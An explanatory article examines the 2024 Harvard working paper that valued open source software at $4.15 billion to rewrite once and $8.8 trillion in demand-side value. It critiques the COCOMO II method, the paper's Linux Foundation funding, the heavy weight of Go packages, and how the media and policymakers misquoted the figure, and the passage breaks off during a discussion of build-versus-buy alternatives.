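# "The Value of Open Source Software": the 2024 paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou and its $8.8 trillion estimate

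## What is the paper, and how did its estimate become so widely quoted?

"The Value of Open Source Software" is a working paper that Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou released through Harvard Business School in January 2024. They tried to value software that people give away by working out what it would cost to write it again. Journalists and foundations now widely quote the larger of their two estimates, $8.8 trillion, and a US government agency has relied on it. These sources often describe the figure as if it measured something other than the cost of rewriting the software.

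Open source software is software whose source code (the text that programmers write and edit) anyone may use, change and share, usually at no charge. Examples include the Firefox browser, the VLC media player and the Python programming language. Most open source software never reaches users under its own name. Programmers publish packages, which are reusable units of code for limited jobs such as handling dates or encrypting a connection, and other programmers build on them instead of rewriting the same code. Commercial software contains many of these packages. Hoffmann (2025), in *Public property as an economic factor*, cites the company Synopsys, which found at least one open source component in 96 percent of codebases and an average of 526 in each application.

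### A good with no price and no sales figures

Economists ordinarily value a good by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open source software is free, so this method values it at zero however many people use it. Nobody knows how many people do, because anyone can copy the code without leaving a sales record. As Nagle told the open source office of George Washington University in GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025), "price is generally zero, and quantity is… we have no idea". He traced his interest in the question to his years in cybersecurity, when an executive approved the release of some internal tools as open source without any economic analysis of the decision.

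Earlier researchers had mostly solved the price half of the problem. If a program has no price, one can use its replacement cost instead, which is the cost of the labour needed to rewrite it from scratch. In the blog post *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, Luis Villa (2024) of the open source company Tidelift recounts that David Wheeler wrote a tool called sloccount, which measured the size of a codebase and converted it into a dollar cost. As early as 2000, this method gave a cost of one to two billion dollars for Debian, a complete operating system built around Linux. But there was no good way to tell how many people used Debian, or which parts of it they used.

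Other researchers avoided the quantity problem by choosing software they could count from outside. Web servers, the programs that send pages to a browser, are visible to anyone on the internet. Hoffmann cites estimates from US data of $2 billion for the Apache web server in 2012 and $4.5 billion for Apache and nginx together in 2018, substantial sums for a small part of open source software. Such estimates can depend heavily on the method. A 2013 valuation of Wikipedia, which Villa also describes, ranged from $2 billion to $80 billion, depending on whether it measured the cost of rewriting the encyclopedia, what readers would pay to keep it, or what a business with that many users would sell for.

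Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou kept replacement cost as their stand-in for price, but improved the measure of quantity by combining two records of what companies use: Census II, a survey of the open source code inside companies' products, and BuiltWith, a dataset of scans that identify the technology behind nearly nine million websites.

The paper gives two figures, which Nagle explained in a short summary when it appeared. The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what it would cost society to rewrite each of the most widely used packages once if they vanished. The demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is what it would cost if open source software did not exist and each company had to write every package it uses. The second figure is more than 2,000 times the first, and it would bring companies' software spending to roughly three and a half times its present level. Both figures are hypothetical, and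 nobody has paid or earned either sum.

### The authors, their funder and the paper's status

Hoffmann, who has a doctorate in economics from Texas A&M University, was a postdoctoral fellow at the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard when the paper came out. Zhou was a doctoral student. Nagle, then an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, had the longest record on the subject. Nagle's CV (2025) lists a 2014 article with Shane Greenstein on the economic contribution of Apache. It also shows that Nagle and Zhou both helped to produce Census II, one of the datasets on which the estimate rests.

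The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit with corporate members that hosts Linux and many other open source projects, published Census II and also sponsored the valuation. Nagle's CV lists four grants from the foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative between 2018 and 2024, totaling about $1.66 million and all held jointly with Karim Lakhani. It also lists two grants of $150,000 each from GitHub, where many open source developers keep their code. The CV does not match grants to papers, so it is unclear how much of the money went into this one.

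In May 2025 the Linux Foundation appointed Nagle its advising chief economist, to lead its research on the economic impact of open source (Linux Foundation, 2025). In the announcement he described his focus as "expanding the open source market position through partnerships, research and advocacy". He moved from Harvard to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same year. He holds both posts, according to *Frank Nagle*, a staff profile from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

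A sponsor's interest in a large number is a reason to examine the method closely, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong. The funding probably helps explain how far the figure spread. The Linux Foundation has a press office and runs regular conferences, and from 2025 it also had one of the paper's authors on hand to present the result.

No journal appears to have published the paper, although the authors had a version ready for a Harvard conference in March 2023, ten months before the public release. In his September 2025 CV, Nagle still listed it as Harvard Business School Working Paper 24-038, without a journal, although he marked several neighbouring entries as under review or as "R&R" (revise and resubmit, a journal's invitation to send in an improved version). In May 2026, the web page of Hoffmann, by then an assistant professor at the University of California, Irvine, listed journals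 for some of the other papers but only the Harvard version of this one. Economists often circulate working papers for years, so the delay need not mean that referees found something wrong. Because of the delay, public criticism of the estimate has come mainly from readers on blogs and forums.

### The first readers

The paper drew attention within days. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog many developers read, quoted the main sentences of the abstract without comment on 22 January 2024 (Willison, 2024). The technology news site The Stack reported that open source was worth up to $8.8 trillion "in value to users" and $4.15 billion to companies on the supply side. Neither description is quite right. Both figures are estimates of what it would cost to pay programmers to recreate the software, and the larger one counts that cost separately for every company that uses it.

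Criticism came almost as quickly. On 25 January, Chad Whitacre, who then worked at the software company Sentry, published *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024), a post that quotes Nagle's summary and disputes it. He argued that companies that lost their free software would buy replacements far more often than build them, but his objection did little to slow the spread of the estimate.

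The most widely reprinted piece from the first wave of coverage was an opinion column by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Bloomberg first published the column, *Open-Source Software Is Worth a Lot More Than You Pay for It*, in late February 2024. In it, Cowen called open source perhaps the greatest "public good" the market economy has produced. TechCentral in South Africa and Advisor Perspectives in the United States reprinted the column on 26 February, and the Taipei Times (2024) did so a week later.

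All three reprints give the replacement cost of open source software as $4.15 trillion instead of $4.15 billion. The three outlets presumably did not each introduce the error, so it was probably in the text that Bloomberg distributed. The misprint makes it look as if accounting for demand only doubles the estimate, to $8.8 trillion, when in the paper the increase is more than two-thousandfold. Readers of the column therefore could not see the most important fact about the $8.8 trillion figure, which is that nearly all of it comes from counting the same code again for each company that uses it.

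Cowen also described $8.8 trillion as the value of "all open-source software" and included Linux-based operating systems in his examples. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou left operating systems out of their data and gave this as a reason to think their estimate is too low.

### Use in policy

On 1 February 2024, Villa wrote that Tidelift would use the $8.8 trillion estimate "liberally" in its responses to the US government's requests for information. He predicted that the estimate would shape debates over the regulation of open source, and thought policymakers could hardly ignore a number in the trillions from Harvard Business School. He had seen something similar in Brussels, where a study for the European Commission estimated that open source adds €65 to €95 billion to the European Union's GDP. Friends there told him the study had helped persuade officials that open source was more than a hobby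 or an American big-tech project.

The estimate reached Washington within months. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comment on AI models with weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) that anyone can download. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, drew on the history of open source software to argue for openness. Its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) describes the paper as an estimate of "the total value created by open source software", at more than $8 trillion.

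The agency's own report followed in July. In NTIA's chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, staff wrote that the open sharing of code "has added trillions to the global economy", and their footnote cited only the working paper. This claim goes well beyond the paper's findings. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou had estimated what companies would spend on rewriting the code if open source did not exist. To calculate how much open source has added to the economy, one would need to know what companies would really have done without it and what they would have produced. The European study at least tried to measure an effect on output, which the Harvard paper did not attempt.

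### The second wave and the drifting claim

In March 2025, fourteen months after its release, the paper became news again. A headline from the German technology publisher Heise gave open source "an economic value of 8.8 trillion dollars", although the article itself, *Harvard study*, correctly explains the figure as what companies would pay to develop everything themselves. The Decoder's *Study* also got the definitions right but presented the research as new. On 21 March, zonkerdonker (2025) started a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Harvard study*, under the Heise headline. Five days later, Willison (2025) posted the same sentences from the abstract that he had posted the year before.

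The Hacker News thread shows how readers respond to the number when they see it as a headline. One commenter used the report's claim that about 3,000 developers account for roughly 95 percent of the value to calculate $2.8 billion per developer, then compared $8.8 trillion with total world wealth and called the study "delusional". The division is correct, but the comparison fails because wealth is a stock of things that exist, while the $8.8 trillion includes the cost of writing one package thousands of times over. Another participant worked out that the "new" study was the January 2024 paper and went back to the text, which led to much better objections.

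Some of the loosest wording came from people close to the research, not from headline writers. In his January 2025 article, Hoffmann defines the demand-side value as what companies would have to spend if they had to "buy or develop" the systems, but the method behind the $8.8 trillion counts only developing. The difference is large because a vendor could write a package once and sell it to thousands of customers. The authors consider that case in an appendix, and their figure for it is tiny by comparison. The Linux Foundation's announcement of Nagle's appointment replaces the companies that would have to spend more with "the global economy", and the cost with "roughly $9 trillion in value".

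A month after that announcement, Nagle gave an interview at a Linux Foundation conference, in a segment that the foundation sponsored. According to SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025), he said that the $9 trillion combined the development time companies save with the profits they make from using open source. The article credits "new research from The Linux Foundation" and doesn't name the paper, so it is just possible that Nagle had another calculation in mind. The figure is more likely the 2024 estimate, rounded up and wrongly described, since that estimate is based on the price of labour and does not include profits.

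The strangest version dates from February 2026, when Nagle spoke at the Linux Foundation's member summit in Napa, California. An attendee's report, All Things Open's *Open source is critical infrastructure, not just a development model*, says open source contributes "an estimated $8.8 trillion in value to AI". The paper's data are from 2020, before the present AI industry existed, and they concern ordinary software packages. Nagle's keynote covered the economics of both open source and AI, and he has separately studied how much companies could save by switching to open AI models, so the attendee may have combined two results. It is hard to tell whether Nagle or the attendee made the mistake.

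The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open source licences, has gone for brevity. Its home page, the Open Source Initiative's *Growing the impact of Open Source around the world*, called those licences the cornerstone of "an 8.8 trillion dollar industry" in June 2026. The size of an industry normally means its sales, and the absence of sales was the authors' whole problem. (The sentence underneath, in smaller type, gives the figure properly as a demand-side value.)

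A few writers have quoted the estimate more carefully. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, wrote *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, a March 2026 post that the Linux Foundation republished on its site. He puts the cost of recreating the software at around $4.2 billion and reports a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for its value to companies, depending on the assumptions. Hardly anyone else who quotes the $8.8 trillion figure mentions the range.

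## How were the $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion calculated?

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou calculated the $4.15 billion by adding up the cost of rewriting each package. For the $8.8 trillion, they multiplied each package's cost by the number of firms that use it, then added up the results. They needed a count of the firms using each package, a measure of the work in each package and a wage for programmers.

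### The usage data

The count of users comes from Census II, which covers the products companies sell, and BuiltWith, which covers their websites. The Linux Foundation and the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard released Census II in 2022, using records from several software composition analysis firms. These firms scan their clients' code and list the open source packages inside it.

*Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025), a blogger's summary of the working paper, gives the size of each dataset. Census II supplied 2.7 million observations of a package in use, covering 261.7 million lines of code. BuiltWith supplied scans of 8.8 million websites, with 142,794 "usage instances" and 82 million lines of code. That is surprisingly few instances, about one for every 62 websites. Perhaps Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou kept only a selection of what BuiltWith detects, or used "instance" to mean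 something other than one package on one site.

Only 18 packages appear in both datasets, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, an article about the research. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou could therefore combine the two with little risk of double counting. A firm could appear twice for the same package only if it used one of those 18 in both a product and a website.

Both datasets miss some use of open source software. Neither is designed to record software that a company writes for its own staff and never sells or puts online, and a company that never hired a scanning firm can appear only through its website. Like the missing operating systems, these gaps lower the estimate. Whitacre thinks the 2020 data date from the end of that year, but he isn't certain.

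### From lines of code to dollars

To measure the work in each package, the authors counted its lines of code and applied COCOMO II, a standard formula for estimating programming effort. Barry Boehm published the original version in 1981, and researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) later revised it under his direction. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the Heise article quotes the version in the paper. In simpler notation, it is:

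E = 2.94 × L^1.0997

L is the length of the package in thousands of lines, and E is the effort in person-months. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a person-month is 152 hours of work, excluding weekends and holidays.

The 2.94 reflects average productivity, so a program of 1,000 lines takes 2.94 person-months. The exponent is slightly above 1, so longer programs take more work per line, because bigger teams spend more of their time communicating and fitting the parts together. USC calculates the exponent from scores for five features of a project, including how familiar the task is and how well the team cooperates. If all five scores are average, they add up to 18.97, and USC adds a hundredth of that sum to a base of 0.91 to get 1.0997. The full formula also has an adjustment factor for things like the skill of the staff and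 the demands of the hardware. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou left this factor at its default of 1 because they had no information about each project.

A package of 10,000 lines would take about 37 person-months to write, since 10 to the power of 1.0997 is about 12.6, and 2.94 times 12.6 is about 37. If a programmer costs $5,000 a month (an assumed round number), writing the package once costs $185,000, its contribution to the supply-side value. If 2,000 firms use the package, writing it separately for each firm would cost $370 million, its contribution to the demand-side value.

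A firm that uses the package in ten products still counts once, because the authors removed repeated use within a firm. However, they count the full cost of the package for every firm that uses it, even if the firm needs only a small part.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou took wage figures from Salary Expert, a provider of pay data. Heise reported that they used figures for the 30 countries with the largest shares of GitHub's users. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), a later survey report that Hoffmann also helped to write, gives the resulting average. Following the working paper, it assumes a "global composite hourly wage" of $45. That is $6,840 for a month of 152 hours, so the 10,000-line package would cost about $253,000 to write once.

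At that wage, $4.15 billion pays for roughly 50,000 programmers for a year, and $8.8 trillion pays for 107 million.

These inputs do not reproduce the published total. The two line counts total about 344 million. Unless the average package is shorter than 1,000 lines, the formula converts them into at least a million person-months, which would cost about $6.9 billion at $45 an hour. Perhaps the blogger's counts include code that the authors dropped before the final calculation, or the authors used a lower wage than the one in the later report.

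A gap of this size hardly matters in a comparison of billions with trillions, but outsiders would need the underlying data to explain it. Whitacre found no link to the data in the paper. When participants on Sustain, a forum about supporting open source, planned to ask Nagle to make the data and model public, Whitacre supported the request.

### Why the larger figure is 2,100 times the smaller

Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100. This is the average number of firms using each package, weighted by what the package costs to write.

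Suppose there were only two packages. One costs $1 million to write and has 3,000 users, and the other costs $100,000 and has 100 users. The simple average is 1,550 users per package. But rewriting both packages once costs $1.1 million, and rewriting them separately for each user costs $3.01 billion, so the average weighted by cost is about 2,700 users.

A typical package could therefore have far fewer than 2,100 users, since a fairly small number of long and popular packages could raise the average to that level. Mistakes about those packages would also affect the results most. If 5,000 firms use a package, overestimating its cost by $100,000 adds $100,000 to the supply-side value and $500 million to the demand-side value.

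### The range and where it comes from

Wladawsky-Berger quotes a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion but doesn't explain what produces it. A LinkedIn summary, *Revealing the Trillion-Dollar Impact of Open Source Software*, attributes the variation to programmers' wages in different countries. It also gives a corresponding range for the supply-side value, which readers can use to check that explanation.

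| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-side value | $1.22 billion | $4.15 billion | $6.22 billion |
| Demand-side value | $2.59 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $13.18 trillion |
| Demand-side divided by supply-side | about 2,120 | about 2,120 | about 2,120 |
| Hourly wage, if the central wage is $45 | about $13 | $45 | about $67 |

The supply-side and demand-side values rise and fall together, and the ratio between them barely changes, so the variation must come from something that changes the cost of every package in the same proportion. Wages would fit, whereas different counts of users would have changed only the demand-side value. The low figure is probably the cost if all the programmers earned the wages of a low-wage country, and the high figure the cost if their pay were closer to that in the United States.

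The range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion shows only how the estimate changes with the wage. The list of packages, the number of firms using each one and the settings of COCOMO II all stay the same. The range is therefore not a margin of error, and the true rebuilding cost could lie outside it if the usage data or the formula is far enough off.

### How well does the formula measure the work?

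COCOMO II estimates can differ widely for programs of the same length. For a program of 100,000 lines, the USC Center for Software Engineering calculates 194 person-months if all five project scores are at their most favourable and 832 if all are at their least favourable. The paper's settings give about 465. The highest estimate is 4.3 times the lowest, nearly as large as the fivefold difference between the low and high wages. The gap is smaller for shorter programs. At 10,000 lines, the same extremes give about 24 and 49 person-months.

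Using the default settings for every package was a reasonable choice, since nobody could have scored each project by hand. The researchers on the European Commission's study of open source had used the same defaults. Some of the errors will also cancel out when many packages are added together, because some projects are harder than average and others easier.

But the errors won't cancel out if open source projects differ as a group from the projects used to fit the formula. USC fitted COCOMO II to 161 projects and advises users to adjust it to their own records. Supporters of the work included Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, the US Army and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so many of the 161 were probably large, formally managed projects. It is hard to know whether the formula overstates or understates the cost of writing a small package for handling dates.

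How developers divide their code also affects the result. One package of 10,000 lines takes 37 person-months, but ten packages of 1,000 lines take a total of 29.4. Splitting a large package into ten small ones, without changing what the code does, cuts its estimated cost by about a fifth.

The most basic objection is to using lines of code at all. The Hacker News commenter who quoted the formula pointed out that it ignores the programming language. Rewriting a package in a language that needs ten times as many lines would make it far more "valuable", although it would do nothing new. The commenter put the increase at ten times, but the formula's exponent makes it about 12.6 times.

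Differences between real languages are usually smaller, but they still matter. USC's manual lists 128 lines of C and 53 lines of Java for the same amount of functionality. A C program would therefore be about 2.4 times as long as a Java program that does the same job, and the formula would make it about 2.6 times as expensive. Rewriting a package to do the same work in half as many lines would probably improve it, but would lower its estimated cost by more than half.

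Line counts also leave out much of the work that keeps software usable. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024), a review of methods for assessing public support of open source, criticises the working paper's approach for ignoring maintenance and non-technical labour. COCOMO II has a procedure for estimating maintenance, but it is separate from the formula that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou used. The $4.15 billion therefore covers writing the packages, but not years of fixing bugs, closing security holes and answering users' questions.

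These objections matter less if the number is used only as a rough rebuilding cost. Longer programs generally take more work, so a line count is a sensible basis for that cost, and an estimate of a few billion dollars for one copy of each package could still be roughly right despite quite large errors in the formula. The number is a much weaker guide to how useful the packages are. A short package that thousands of firms depend on may matter more to them than a long one, but the formula reflects only that it would be cheaper to rewrite.

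### Would companies really spend "3.5 times more"?

The paper's "3.5 times more" claim about software spending also depends on the $8.8 trillion. Whitacre traced the calculation to the paper's estimate that companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion to that and dividing the $12.2 trillion total by $3.4 trillion gives about 3.6. The published 3.5 may reflect rounding in the inputs.

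The phrase "3.5 times more" exaggerates the result. Companies would spend about 3.6 times as much as they do now, an increase of 2.6 times their present spending. An increase of 3.5 times their present spending would bring the total to $15.3 trillion.

A more serious problem is that the calculation adds a yearly expense to a one-time cost. Companies spend the $3.4 trillion every year. The $8.8 trillion is the cost of rebuilding all the code that had accumulated by about 2020, which companies would pay only once. The sum is therefore correct for a single year in which companies paid the whole rebuilding cost, but not for the years after that.

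Even that single year is unrealistic for software. Boysel and colleagues put total pay for US software developers at roughly $225 billion a year. At that rate, $8.8 trillion would pay all of them for 39 years. Companies would have to spread the rebuilding over a long period, which would make the yearly increase much smaller. Over ten years, it would add $880 billion a year and bring spending to about 1.3 times its 2020 level.

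Maintenance would raise the figure again, since each company would have to maintain its own version of every package. The $8.8 trillion does not include this yearly cost. Spending would stay at 3.6 times its present level only if maintaining the code cost as much every year as writing it did, which is hard to believe.

Villa touched on the same distinction soon after the paper came out, when he called the European Commission study's estimate of open source's contribution to GDP a "more dynamic, annual measure" than older estimates of what it would cost to rewrite a body of code. He did not apply it to the 3.5-times claim.

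Nagle and Hoffmann evidently know the difference between a one-time cost and annual spending. In their survey report with Boysel, they call the $4.15 billion a "one-time cost", and Whitacre says he learned the terms "stock and flow variables" from the working paper. But when Nagle summarised the paper in 2024, he gave the 3.5-times claim without a time period, and Hoffmann did the same a year later. Neither mentioned that the claim combines a year's spending with a one-time cost, and none of the readers who quote it reports such a caveat from the paper.

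## Which developers, languages and industries account for the value?

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou valued each package separately, so they could also break down their totals by developer, programming language and the industry that uses the code. Their most quoted result is that about 3,000 programmers, 5 percent of the developers in the data, account for more than 93 percent of the supply-side value and more than 96 percent of the demand-side value. The results on languages get less attention but matter more for judging the $8.8 trillion estimate, because well over half of it comes from packages in one language, Go.

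### How the authors credited developers

According to *Code for Free, Worth Trillions*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou used GHTorrent, a record of activity on GitHub, to identify who had worked on each project. A project's code and history are kept in a repository, which programmers change through saved sets of edits called commits. *Papers We Love (FOSS Edition)*, a post on the forum of the Indian open source foundation FOSS United, quotes the paper as giving each developer a share of a repository equal to their share of its commits.

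In the earlier example, a 10,000-line package costs about $253,000 to write once. A developer who made 60 of its 100 commits gets 60 percent of the credit, or about $152,000 of supply-side value. If 2,000 firms use the package, the developer's share of the demand-side value is about $304 million.

The forum poster doubts that commits measure work well. Some teams combine tens or hundreds of commits into one before adding them to the main code, and a bug that takes tens of hours to find may need only a one-line change. But he accepts that every simple measure has similar faults. These errors mostly shift credit between people on the same project, so they would probably distort a ranking of individuals more than the overall pattern.

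If 3,000 people are 5 percent of the developers, the data cover about 60,000. These are contributors to widely used packages, a small part of everyone who has ever published open source code. The percentage also depends on how many occasional contributors the data include. Someone who once corrected a typo presumably counts as a developer, and excluding such people would make the same 3,000 a larger percentage of the total.

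Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou reject the idea that a few very popular projects fully explain this concentration. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they say that the top programmers also contributed to "a substantial number of repositories". The two percentages also show that popularity alone can't be the cause, since the supply-side value doesn't depend on how many firms use a package but is almost as concentrated as the demand-side value.

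The finding doesn't show how many people it takes to maintain open source. Whitacre had assumed that a sustainable open source community would need 10,000 to 100,000 engineers, but after reading the paper he thought he was probably off by a factor of ten. He may have abandoned his estimate too quickly. The 60,000 contributors in the data fall within his original range, and although 3,000 of them get most of the credit for existing code, that doesn't mean 3,000 people could maintain it alone.

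The finding also doesn't show whether the 3,000 developers are volunteers. In the Hacker News thread on the Heise article, one participant suspected that companies employ many of them, because he or she found it hard to imagine anyone being so productive in their spare time. Another asked for evidence of a similar claim, and nobody in the thread provided any.

### What does $2.8 billion per developer mean?

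The same thread contains a calculation of $2.8 billion per developer (95 percent of $8.8 trillion, divided by 3,000) and a guess that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, accounts for about 60 percent of the value. Torvalds's work on Linux itself is not part of the estimate, because Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou excluded operating systems.

The supply-side value is a more sensible starting point. Ninety-three percent of $4.15 billion, divided among 3,000 developers, is about $1.3 million each, which would pay for nearly 16 years of full-time work at $45 an hour. The other 57,000 average about $5,100, or less than three weeks' work.

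An average of 16 years is long, given that GitHub was only 12 years old in 2020, although some of the projects are older than GitHub. Perhaps the COCOMO II formula overestimates the time these programmers needed. Other people may also have done some of the work attributed to them based on commit counts. Still, $1.3 million is an estimate of what it would cost to pay someone to redo one developer's share of the work.

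The $2.8 billion is that same work counted about 2,200 times, once for each firm that would have to repeat it. Without open source, the money would go to the thousands of other programmers whom firms would hire to write their own versions, so it can't be the developer's wage, even hypothetically.

A developer's marginal product is how much less the economy would produce without that one person, if everyone else could adjust. It could be quite small, because someone else might have written a similar package a few months later. It could also be larger than the developer's share of the commits, if the project would have failed without them. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou can't distinguish these cases, because they divide the whole cost of a package among the people who worked on it and don't estimate what would have happened without any one of them.

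If a developer left tomorrow, the code would still be there, and its licence would let other people use and change it. Firms would lose the developer's future work, such as fixing bugs and reviewing other people's changes. The cost of writing the existing code doesn't measure that loss.

The study can't be used to compare developers' productivity, because it has no data on how many hours each person worked. It therefore can't answer one commenter's question about whether it supports the idea of the "10x" or "100x" developer, who is supposed to be ten or a hundred times as productive as a colleague. On the supply side, the top 3,000 developers average about 250 times as much credit as everyone else. But someone who has maintained a project for a decade will have far more commits than someone who sent in a single fix, even if both work at the same speed.

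### Dependence on a few maintainers

The risk of depending on one person is real, but the distribution of credit among developers is a poor guide to it. Readers may still take the 3,000 as a measure of how fragile open source is, and Nagle and his colleagues have encouraged this concern. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* quotes them warning boards that one person "getting run over by a bus may blow up the whole company".

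A developer's share of the value doesn't measure how hard they would be to replace. A programmer who made 5 percent of the commits in each of 200 large packages would get a great deal of credit, even if every package had many other active contributors and could carry on without her. Someone who alone maintains a 500-line package used by 5,000 firms would get far less. By the paper's method, that package would cost about $9,400 to write, which gives its maintainer a demand-side value of $47 million, less than a fiftieth of the $2.8 billion average. But if that maintainer left, the 5,000 firms could have nobody to fix a security hole.

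Census II comes closer to measuring this risk. The Linux Foundation's *A Summary of Census II* reports that in one dataset, 136 developers wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code added to the top 50 packages. That averages fewer than three developers per package, though some may have worked on several. The summary also describes contributors abandoning older packages as a known problem.

Even these numbers describe past work. A programmer who wrote most of a package and left years ago may still account for most of its commits, while the person who now answers security reports has only a few. A company would learn more about its own exposure by checking how many people are now active on each package it uses and whether any of them could take over from the others.

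### Six languages, and mostly one

The authors broke down the value for six groups of programming languages, which together make up 84 percent of the demand-side value, or about $7.4 trillion. *Papers We Love (FOSS Edition)* gives the supply-side value of each:

| Language | Supply-side value | Share of $4.15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $803 million | 19% |
| JavaScript | $758 million | 18% |
| Java | $658 million | 16% |
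| C, including C++ and C# | $406 million | 10% |
| TypeScript | $317 million | 8% |
| Python | about $55 million | 1% |
| All others | about $1.15 billion | 28% |

Python's tiny share is odd, since it was the second most popular language on GitHub, according to Heise. Python programs tend to be short, which lowers their cost under the formula, but this could hardly explain a value one-twelfth of Java's. Companies also use a lot of Python for internal analysis, which neither source of usage data is designed to record, so Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou may have missed much of it.

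Go, a language that Google developed, is only slightly ahead of JavaScript on the supply side. On the demand side, Heise puts Go's value at more than $5 trillion, over four times that of JavaScript in second place. That is at least 57 percent of the $8.8 trillion.

Alex Gaynor, an open source maintainer, gives Go a much higher share. In *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, he writes that the best paper he knows on the subject attributes 90 percent of the value to software in Go, and he takes this as a sign that such studies are unreliable. He doesn't name the paper there, but his description fits this one. Go can't account for 90 percent of the total, because all six languages together make up only 84 percent. It could be 90 percent of the six-language subtotal, but that would be about $6.7 trillion, which Heise is unlikely to have described as "more than five". The source of Gaynor's figure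 is unclear, but 57 percent is also a startling share for one language, so his suspicion doesn't depend on the higher number.

Whitacre noticed Go's outsized effect on the demand side too, and asked why the authors had included it. They took the other five groups from GitHub's ranking of the top languages for 2020, but he says Go was not in the top ten. They explained that Go was "an increasingly widely used language", which didn't satisfy him. He also asked why they merged C++ and C# into C but kept TypeScript separate from JavaScript.

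Grouping C# with C while separating TypeScript from JavaScript is hard to defend. C# is a separate language and in many ways closer to Java, whereas TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript that programmers convert into ordinary JavaScript before running it. Merging JavaScript and TypeScript would give them a supply-side value of $1.08 billion and push Go into second place. On the demand side, Go would still lead, with more than twice their combined value.

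None of these choices changes the headline figures. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou included every language in the totals and used the six groups only for the breakdown, and Whitacre himself found no direct connection between the totals and the breakdown. If they had left Go out of the breakdown, its $5 trillion would have been counted under a large "other" category. Adding Go was useful because it shows readers where most of the value comes from.

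### Why Go makes the total fragile

The cost-weighted average is about 2,100 firms per package, but it is at least 6,200 for Go and at most about 1,100 for the other languages combined. Go's dominance therefore comes almost entirely from how many firms use its packages, and only slightly from the amount of code.

Companies may really use Go packages that widely. GitHub's ranking doesn't rule it out, because a language with relatively few programmers can still produce packages that thousands of firms rely on. *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* takes the result as a sign of Go's growing importance, but a quirk in the data could also produce it. For example, one Go repository can contain many packages. If a firm used one small package and the authors counted every line in that package's repository, they would greatly overestimate how much code the firm would need to rewrite. The published summaries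 don't show whether anything like this happened.

If Go packages had the same average number of users as other packages, Go's demand-side value would fall from $5 trillion to about $0.9 trillion, and the total from $8.8 trillion to about $4.7 trillion.

A few packages could account for most of Go's $5 trillion. Under the paper's formula, a package of a million lines costs about $40 million to write at $45 an hour. If 10,000 firms use it, it adds $400 billion to the demand-side value, so 13 such packages would account for the whole $5 trillion. The real distribution may be much more even. A list of the 20 Go packages with the highest demand-side value, with the length and number of users of each, would probably show better than any other single table whether the $8.8 trillion is believable.

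### The industry figures cover only websites

The paper also ranks industries by the value of the open source software they use. According to *Papers We Love (FOSS Edition)*, professional, scientific and technical services rank highest at about $43 billion, followed by retail at $36 billion and administrative, support and waste services at $35 billion. Mining, utilities and agriculture are near the bottom. In an article for the logistics industry, Hoffmann puts transport and storage at around $8 billion, 15th of 20 sectors.

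These sums are far too small to be shares of the $8.8 trillion demand-side value. Even if all 20 sectors matched the largest, they would total only $860 billion. Assuming the three highest figures quoted are the top three, the ranking implies a total between roughly $210 billion and $550 billion, or 2 to 6 percent of the demand-side value.

The paper's phrase "externally facing value" probably explains this. It seems to mean the software on firms' websites. If so, the industry figures leave out all the code inside the products that firms sell, perhaps because the scanning companies behind Census II did not share their clients' industries. Hoffmann doesn't mention this limit and gives the $8 billion straight after the $8.8 trillion, so a reader could easily conclude that logistics accounts for less than a thousandth of the value of open source. Its share of the website total is roughly 1.5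 to 4 percent.

He also concludes from logistics' 15th place that the sector still has high potential for using open source, which doesn't follow. The ranking isn't adjusted for sector size, and a scan of a company's website would not detect the software that runs its warehouse.

The number of firms in a sector probably also affects its total a great deal. If 10,000 small consultancies each have a website that uses a $100,000 package, they add $1 billion to the total for professional services. Ten large electricity companies using the same package add $1 million to the total for utilities, however many customers they serve. The authors suggest that mining, utilities and agriculture rank low because software plays less of a role outside the service sector. That may be part of the reason, but this method would also give a low rank to sectors with few firms, or with many firms that have no website,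 even if they depended heavily on open source.

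## Does $8.8 trillion measure what open source is worth?

The $8.8 trillion figure probably doesn't measure what open source is worth. Firms would spend that much only if each one rewrote every open source package it uses, and most would have cheaper options, such as buying a replacement, writing only the part they need, or doing without. For the packages in the data, the figure is closer to an upper limit on what firms would lose without them than to an estimate of the loss. But it leaves out some large benefits of open source, so it isn't an upper limit on what open source as a whole is worth.

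### Would firms build or buy?

Whitacre argues that a firm can get software in three ways: build it, buy it or "borrow" it, his word for using open source. Without open source, a firm could still build or buy, but the paper's main method, the labour-market approach, includes only building. On the Sustain forum, Whitacre gave the example of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, which he thinks tens of thousands of companies use. Under the labour-market approach, each company would write its own replacement for curl. Whitacre finds it obvious that one company would write it and sell it to the others.

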